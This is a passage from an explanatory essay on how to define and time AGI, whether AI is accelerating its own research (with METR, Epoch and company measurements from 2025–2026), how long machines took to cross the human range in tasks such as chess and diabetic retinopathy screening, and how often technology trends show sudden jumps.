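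The companies gave predictability as the reason for the new agreement and did not say that AGI was impossible to define. Still, the clause shows how hard the term is to use when a contract depends on it. Both sides can tell when a given year arrives, but to use AGI as the trigger, they first had to trust one side's judgment and then appoint a panel to settle disputes.

### Is AGI a milestone?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone and that a company's announcement of it would give nobody a reason to act. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, which clearly worked once they exploded and had immediate effects on the war. They see no such visible threshold for AGI and expect no sudden effects when a system meets one definition or another.

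Their main reason is that inventions change the economy only as people adopt them. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise work, and governments have to write new rules. Electricity and computers took decades to spread this way. Even in the Industrial Revolution, the economy grew by less than 3% a year on average, and the transformation came from sustaining that growth for a long time. Workers also move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so the kinds of human work that are valuable keep changing.

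Narayanan and Kapoor also see a problem with any definition of AGI. People care about AGI because of what it might do to the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself. The same system could transform an economy that reorganises around it and barely affect one that doesn't. They conclude that people can tell only in retrospect whether a particular system was the one that mattered.

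Early adoption has been faster than the historical examples suggest. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the share who had adopted personal computers after three years. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company, and by late 2025 only 21% of American workers said that AI did at least some of their work.

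The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a different explanation for the confusion over AGI. He thinks the definitions blur because AGI is close. A traveller in Tokyo can say "I'm going to New York" and be perfectly clear, but a taxi driver at the New York airport needs an address. Similarly, when AGI seemed fifty years away, it hardly mattered if two definitions would be met five years apart. In 2026, the same gap can mean that AGI already exists under one definition but not under the other.

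Irving's explanation fits the past few years well, since the definitions in the table give dates from 2023 to some time in the future. It is also compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. If machines meet one definition after another over several years, no single date has to be special, even if a great deal changes over the whole period. However, definitions can also blur because companies profit from loose ones, so disagreement about the word is weak evidence that very capable AI is near, and test scores are better evidence.

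Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow because society takes a long time to adopt a technology. The delay is much shorter when an AI company uses its own models for AI research, because it needs no outside customers and can adopt a new model the day it is ready.

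## AI research: the task that could speed up the others

A machine that surpassed people at AI research could help build better systems for translation, driving, mathematics and AI research itself, so machines could surpass people sooner at every remaining task. A better chess program, by contrast, improves only chess. AI research is therefore the task that matters most to the view that machines will surpass people in a single event. In the full version of I. J. Good's feedback loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

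No system does AI research on its own yet, but AI companies use their models throughout their research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* presents the conclusions of a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about what that means. Some expected full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as another software tool like those researchers have always used.

### Which parts machines do

AI research includes writing code, running experiments, choosing questions and judging results. Epoch AI, the group behind the FrontierMath test, divided the work at leading laboratories into 62 tasks and rated AI's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). The table combines these ratings, as the website Globaia presents them, with Google DeepMind's account of its own research.

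| Part of the work | AI's role in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | Leads, and a person approves the result |
| Producing training data and launching experiments | Leads, and a person approves the result |
| Designing experiments and working out why training went wrong | Helps, but people remain essential |
| Choosing questions and dividing up computing power | Helps people think, and people decide |
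| Deciding which models to release | Helps people think, and people decide |

Epoch AI calls its ratings best guesses. Anthropic used the same scale on 378 kinds of task in its own research and found that its model Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. None of the work was fully automated. Claude also produced the ratings, a possible conflict of interest. Its ratings matched a staff member's exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task.

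These ratings show who does the work but not who does it better, since a laboratory may give a task to AI because AI is faster or cheaper. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined AI-written software changes that had passed automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A comparison based only on the tests would therefore set too early a date for when AI surpassed people at programming. There is no test for choosing research questions, so the only evidence is that laboratories still leave that decision to people.

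### When progress feeds on itself

Whether AI research speeds up without limit depends on a race between speed and difficulty. A more able AI does research faster, but researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. If ability has just doubled,

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × (growth in work needed ÷ growth in research speed)

Suppose AI ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and research speed doubles whenever ability does. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings last 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Some resource would run out long before that, but progress could become extremely fast first. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, they all last 12 months and growth is steady. If each takes more than twice as much,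 progress slows down.

Growth becomes runaway whenever research speed keeps increasing by a larger factor than difficulty does. Both factors are hard to measure. Some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, but such predictions depend on the models' inputs.

### The part that doesn't speed up

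The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, their part holds up the rest. When AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s,

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 90 of those hours of work ten times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, so with the 10 hours people still have to do, the project takes 19 hours, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave those 10 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold while people still have to do that tenth of the work.

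Leaving a small share of the work to humans can also stop a runaway process. The next table compares an AI that does all the work with one that does 90% of it, using the earlier case in which each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before.

| Doubling of AI's ability | Months if AI does all the work | Months if AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Third | 6.8 | 8.8 |
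| Fourth | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Sixth | 2.8 | 11.7 |

When people do a tenth of the work, progress speeds up a little and then slows again. After AI's speed has doubled five times, it does its own part 32 times as fast as at the start, but research as a whole goes only 7.8 times as fast. If AI then learned to do the last tenth at the same speed, research would speed up another fourfold, so gradual automation could end in an abrupt acceleration.

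When code takes less effort to produce, researchers write more of it, so the mix of work in real laboratories changes. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. The gain is far below eightfold because coding is only part of the job. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

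Computing power is another possible bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test new ideas, however many they have. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the whole industry was short of computing power because the supply depended on decisions made two years earlier (Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*). He added that some scarcity is useful because it pushes researchers toward more efficient methods.

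### How long a task AI can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the professionals take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

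To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

where k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes when METR first tested it in late 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Those two figures make k about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would succeed at about a fifth of 40-hour tasks, but the tasks would have to be as short as seven minutes for it to succeed at nine in ten.

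The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have since exceeded that pace. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward, and reports that the longest horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

The latest figures are also the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that very few of the original 170 tasks took people more than five hours, so a few successes or failures could change the estimate a lot. METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, but by May even the larger set could not reliably measure the best models.

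METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most research depends on earlier conversations and half-finished work, so a model with a 17-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a researcher for two days. The people METR timed were also new to the tasks, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

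### A steeper line on Epoch's index

Time horizons are measured mainly on software tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests into one score for each model. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this ability, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

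The change was mostly faster improvement, with a small jump as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves and found that two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The best score went from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 with OpenAI's o1-mini in September. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 1.1 years. It took nearly three months, so the jump put AI about ten months ahead of the trend, far too little to count as a discontinuity.

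The estimated date of the acceleration depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests, because it shows up in tests of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though it had just a year of earlier scores for comparison.

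Better training could explain most of this change, so the change is weak evidence on whether AI was speeding up research in 2024. The latest scores are more suggestive. The best score rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, a gain in five months that would take about ten at a rate of 14 points a year. But a single large gain could be luck with one release or the start of faster progress.

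### Google's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole. The finding was based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff, according to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's working code, but in September staff handed only 11.9% of changes over to AI completely, up from 7.5% in April.

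DeepMind also tracks its Gemini models on an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterward, or 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but six months of scores are too few to rule out a real speed-up of that size. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

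*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities. This contradicts the October explanation, though it may also reflect newer models, since Google had by then released three others alongside Argon. The October report has the advantage of measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was giving an interview about how well the company was competing.

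In October, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", while Pichai said it was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" (Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). The remarks are compatible, because Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next model, while Pichai was talking about models doing it alone.

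### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

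Some of the evidence is public. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index before October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, which is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

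The estimate depends partly on which models are included. Anthropic had reported 1.7 for an earlier set of its models, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased ones. Adding other companies' models to the trend lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR could explain this drop in two ways. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would make 1.4 closer to the truth, or those rivals may have tuned their earlier models to the tests, which would make 1.4 too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case even a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration.

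Outsiders can't check much of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell by how much. McCandlish wrote that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

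### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff believed the speed-up was much larger. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

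Under the bottleneck formula, if AI made 45% of a laboratory's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the laboratory as a whole would work only 1.7 times as fast.

People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster (IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*). Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgment is still a reason to distrust the polls. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

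Public research offers a check that doesn't depend on opinion. In August, METR (2026) looked at contests in which people compete to train small AI systems more efficiently. One uses nanoGPT, a small language model, and another uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The discovery of mathematical results and software security flaws had clearly sped up, but progress in these contests had not, even though AI had contributed to some records. METR found this puzzling because AI had done well on similar problems in experiments.

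### Why the measurements differ

The measurements compare different things over different periods.

| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Length of software tasks that public models can do | Doubling every 129 days since 2023 |
| Epoch AI's index | Scores of the best public models | 14 points a year, up from 6 |
| Google DeepMind's index | Scores of Gemini models | 30% faster since April 2026, not significant |
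| METR's Anthropic assessment | Scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | About 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
| Public training contests | Efficiency of training small systems | No clear change |

Epoch's acceleration and Anthropic's are separate events. The first reasoning models came out midway through the period METR used as its slow baseline, so Anthropic's doubling came on top of most of the earlier acceleration. DeepMind and Anthropic may disagree less than headlines suggest. A 30% speed-up is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and a company with less access to the strongest coding models might well see a speed-up of that size.

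The contest results are harder to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, perhaps because the contests lack the resources of a large laboratory, which can run thousands of AI agents at once. But they are the only evidence in the table that shows the effect of better research methods alone, since a model's test scores can also rise because its developer spent more on training it.

### A single step or a loop

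The pace of progress could have doubled because AI tools gave researchers a one-time boost, or because of a loop in which each better model speeds up work on the next. Looking only at public models, thezvi notes, one could argue for a single step when Anthropic produced Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models make that harder to believe, but Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump still fits the data as well as a loop does.

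METR found no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers mentioned "signs of life".

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, put METR's estimate into its own model on 10 November. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning one that can do all of a company's coding and has research judgment as good as its best people's. Three months earlier, even the author who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of the current pace below 4%. The group calls the analysis highly preliminary, and it depends on METR's estimate for one company. The Scheme writers think that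 if the real speed-up is only a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, AI far beyond human ability is more likely to arrive around 2030.

The coming year should help separate the two explanations. If the doubled pace merely holds, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate, or about 30 points on Anthropic's index. If there is a loop, the AI Futures model predicts four to five years of progress, or 60 to 75 points.

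## How the crossings compare, and how common jumps are in technology

AI research is the least complete of the eight crossings, since people still choose the questions and judge the results. Most of the others are far enough along to compare. AI Impacts has dated two more cases, a video game and a medical diagnosis, which add some variety because so many of the other cases are board games.

### StarCraft and diabetic eye disease

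StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. It came out in 1998 with a computer opponent that could see everything the other player did. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) still dates the start of the crossing to 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs gave Korzekwa the impression that a program without this advantage could have beaten a new player even then.

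In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional known as MaNa 5–0 at StarCraft II. MaNa had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the result puts AlphaStar among strong professionals, not above the best. Many observers also complained that it won by controlling its armies faster and more precisely than any human could. Korzekwa (2019) largely agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. If the task is to outwit an opponent at human speed, 2018 may be too early an end date.

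Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and specialists diagnose it from photographs. A good test needs high sensitivity (the share of sick people it catches) and high specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson collected both figures for specialists and programs. The table applies them to 1,000 imaginary patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

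| | Cases found, out of 100 | False alarms among 900 healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average specialist | 82 | 45 |
| Program of 1996 | 88 | 149 |
| Program of 2013 | 97 | 369 |
| Google's program of 2016 | 98 | 59 |

The programs found more cases than the specialists from the start, but they also raised many false alarms. Johnson concludes that they took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, although the dates given, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. Google's program still raised a few more false alarms than the average specialist, so it is safer to say that it only matched the specialists.

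Products on sale can lag well behind the best research system. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reports another study, with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 images, in which doctors working with an AI system did better than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes.

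### The cases side by side

The "jump" column gives the number of years of earlier progress that the largest known advance was worth.

| Task | Start | End | Years | Main method | Jump | What people still do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956–61 | 1994 | 33–38 | Search | Too little data | Nothing, since a program can play without ever losing |
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 or 2006 | 40 or 49 | Search | None of ten years or more | Almost nothing |
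| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Random playouts, then neural networks | 5 or 21 years | Seeing through the ring attack |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, for professional level | About 20 | Hand-written rules, then neural networks | Not measured | Unclear |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, near expert level | 2016 | 20 | Image analysis, then neural networks | Not measured | Catching some of the programs' mistakes |
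| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Neural networks | 3 or 4 years | Everyday objects in unfamiliar photographs, as of 2020 |
| Translation | Unclear | Not established | – | Neural networks | Not measured | Long or difficult texts, as of 2024 |
| Driving | 2007 | By 2024, for the average driver | About 17 | Sensors and trained software | Not measured | Road closures and other rare situations |
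| Mathematics | 2021 | 2026 | 5 | Language models | 7.5 to over 33 years | Explaining results and choosing problems |
| AI research | Unclear | Not finished | – | Language models | None, but a faster pace | Choosing questions and judging results |

### Have crossings become shorter?

The crossings that began in the 1950s took three to five decades, while those that began after 2010 took three to five years. Part of that difference arises because the comparison includes only finished crossings. A crossing that began in 2012 and has already ended cannot have lasted more than 14 years. Slower crossings that began at the same time are still going on, so they are left out. Household robots may turn out to be one of these.

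The starting dates also follow different rules. The count for chess and Go starts with the first program of any kind to reach beginner level, while the count for mathematics starts with language models, although machines had overtaken people at arithmetic in the 1940s. Under the rule used for chess, mathematics took about eighty years. Go would look very fast if it were counted the way mathematics is, because KataGo went from random play to beyond top professional level in 19 days of training.

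The top of the human range also differs between tasks. The best chess player is the best of many millions who have tried. AI Impacts points out that sorting ImageNet pictures is not a popular activity, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do it after years of practice. If such a person had raised the top of the range, machines would have taken longer to cross it.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. A Slate Star Codex reader, writing as alexsloat, commented that people hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance. Nobody stages one in compiling spreadsheets, where people would lose at once, or in political glad-handing, where the computer would. The older record therefore leaves out tasks that machines passed in a single step. Grace gives arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games as examples of quick crossings. If the record included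 more of these, the early crossings would look shorter on average.

Recent tests have a different bias. Researchers write a new test when models do too well on the last one, and they tend to set it a little above what the best models can do, so models have only a short distance to go. Some records also miss the start of the crossing. The project behind *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to time more crossings but changed course, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

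Comparing only games removes some of these problems and shows a much gentler decline. The crossing took 33 to 49 years for draughts and chess, over 30 for Go and about 20 for StarCraft. Backgammon does not fit this pattern neatly, since its crossing began long before StarCraft existed but took only about two decades, according to Grace.

The better evidence for a change of pace comes from language models. Since 2023, they have typically gone from well below experts to at least expert level within one or two years on tests in many subjects. In 2015, Grace saw no clear reason why a general method should progress faster than narrow ones, but language models have since done so on written tasks with checkable answers. There is no comparable evidence for physical work.

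### Why the human range proved wide

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein close together on his scale because their brains have nearly the same design, and he concludes that a machine should pass from one to the other quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, agrees that the brains are alike but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. Grace compares them to rocket cars of one design, some of which go hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move because a fuel tank is broken. Repairing a slow car takes an afternoon. Someone building a car from scratch who has just matched the slowest one has no such quick repair, and may be two centuries of engineering away from the fastest.

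Grace extends the point to the brain of a dead person, which can closely resemble a living one. Machines surpassed the abilities of dead people long ago, but this was no sign that they would soon surpass living people. A reader objected that electrical activity matters most, and a dead brain has none. Grace agreed that the difference was important, but replied that important differences can be invisible in the brain's structure.

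In humans, harmful mutations could be the equivalent of the broken fuel tanks. Every generation acquires new ones, and natural selection removes them at a limited rate, so some are always present. How widely ability varies depends on the balance between new mutations and their removal. That variation would exist whether intelligence was easy or hard to design, so it is little help in predicting how long engineers will need to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. Grace allows that the variation would be informative if the damage from a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of a typical improvement.

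Researchers have found large differences in performance among people doing the same work. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study of laboratories in which the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile in a quarter of the time mediocre runners take, despite having much the same kind of body.

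Mutations cannot explain the whole range, however, because so much of it comes from practice. A chess world champion has thousands more hours of practice than a beginner. On ImageNet, the annotator who practised more made fewer than half as many errors as the other, though this compares only two people. A reader of Grace's essay on chess argued that if most of the distance from beginner to champion comes from training, a slow crossing shows that training and talent together cover a wide range, and the range of general intelligence could still be narrow. Mutations also don't explain why machines took forty years to cross the human range in chess and three on ImageNet.

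In his post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considered three further explanations and raised objections to two of them.

The first is that the human brain is badly suited to tasks such as chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second. People may likewise play chess with a brain built for other things, and differ greatly in how much of its power they can use. If so, a beginner's chess may be close to the worst chess possible.

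Another explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even a small fraction of human ability is a large amount. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of a machine's progress would then be within the human range. Alexander thought this seemed to explain all the data, though he found it shocking that humans would be so far ahead. He offered brain size as a very rough check. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, while the smallest was 550 larger than a big chimpanzee brain.

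AI Impacts' dates allow a test of these two explanations, because they include the time machines took to reach beginner level.

| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 4–10 | 33–38 |
| Chess | About 0 | 40–49 |
| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 20, to professional level |
| Image recognition | Over 14 | 3 |

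In chess, the first complete program played about as well as a beginner. If humans were far beyond other animals at everything, the second number should be larger than the first in every row of the table, but in image recognition it is much smaller. The explanation that human brains are unsuited to some tasks predicts this difference, since evolution prepared people to see but not to play chess. The scores of the five trained people tested on ImageNet also fit this explanation, since they were closer together on objects than on the whole test, which includes many breeds of dog. However, one row of the table is limited evidence, and the weak baselines for ImageNet limit it further.

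Alexander himself raised driving as an objection to this explanation. The brain is built for steering around objects, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Waymo's cars now have a lower rate of injury crashes than the average driver, but the crossing to that point took about 17 years, so the objection still has force. It is weaker because crash rates don't measure skill alone. Much of the difference between human drivers comes from drinking, tiredness and phone use, which have nothing to do with how well the brain is suited to driving.

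The last explanation is that a machine spends years in the human range because it is superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, and the two average out. The cases support this explanation better than the others. Waymo's cars are safer than people in ordinary traffic but worse at road closures, and KataGo beats professionals but loses to the ring attack. Alexander accepted that machines were uneven, but was surprised that the average fell within the narrow range of human ability so often.

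This is less surprising if a task has many parts. Suppose a task has ten equally important parts, and a machine masters one every four years, going from useless to perfect at that part overnight. Its total score rises by 10 points each time. If a beginner scores 20 and the best person 90, the machine takes 28 years to cross the range, although it was never at human level on any single part. People also tend to stage contests only where the result is in doubt, which makes such averages look more common than they are.

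Several of these explanations can be true together, but they have different implications for future progress. If the chess crossing was slow because human brains are poorly suited to chess, machines might cross faster on tasks that suit the brain. If humans are far beyond other animals, machines have a long way to go within the human range. But Alexander adds that evolution would then have covered the same distance very quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works.

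### How AI Impacts counted jumps

Other technologies provide a base rate for sudden jumps, which is an estimate of how likely one is when nothing is known about the particular case. Grace and colleagues examined 37 trends (38 in the full results), from building heights to syphilis deaths.

AI Impacts reports that its researchers began by collecting about ninety suggested cases of abrupt progress. These came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on the group's website, and searches for graphs with a sudden step. For each technology, the researchers looked for a measure with usable historical data. At every data point, they judged by eye whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential, and over what period, then calculated how many years ahead of that trend the new point was. Finally, a researcher decided whether the departure from the trend was clear enough to count as robust.

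Sixty-three events put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. Only fifteen of them were robust, and these ten were worth more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
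| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
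| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump can depend on the trend used for comparison. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The choice of measure matters as much. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

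Grace expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if the list of ten jumps gained or lost more than three after corrections. Selection is a larger problem for estimating a base rate, because the team went looking for jumps. They found a large, robust one in 32% of the trends, which AI Impacts treats as a loose upper limit on how often such jumps occur in technology generally.

The base rate also depends on whether one counts years or progress. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the trends, because many of the other years brought hardly any. AI Impacts describes an "extremely low base rate", which is accurate when counting years. The 14% figure is the better guide for a technology that makes a century's worth of progress in a decade, as AI arguably has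 in some fields. The century threshold for a large jump is also demanding. A jump worth 15 years would upset most plans for AI, and 42% of the trends had a robust jump of ten years or more.

Only two of the trends, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, involved AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) does see a discontinuity in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won. The two accounts agree about the data, in which AlexNet was visibly above the trend line, but by less than AI Impacts' threshold.

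The 16 product features the team looked at, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for everything else. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that jumps are more likely on neglected measures because people who care a great deal about a measure search hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. A single determined builder can leap ahead on a measure that others have neglected. The steamship Great Eastern, for example, existed largely because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it a good idea, and it never filled its holds.

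Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. Epoch AI's index of AI models showed something similar in 2024, when a small step up was followed by faster growth.

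### Jumps that come from gradual progress

Two of the ten jumps came from technologies that had been improving for years on other measures. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic meant flying about 1,600 miles.

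Over the next 16 years aeroplanes gained both range and speed, while liners became only slightly faster. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But airspeed records have no jump in 1919, and only one worth more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976.

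Long-range missiles repeated the pattern in August 1957, when the Soviet R-7 made its first successful test flight. The time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so how far it goes depends on how fast it is moving when its engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance is

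range = speed² ÷ g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 1,600 miles, or 2,575 kilometres, takes a speed of about 5,000 metres a second. Fired at the best angle, 45 degrees, the missile then moves horizontally at about 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft to have crossed the Atlantic by 1945 averaged 288.

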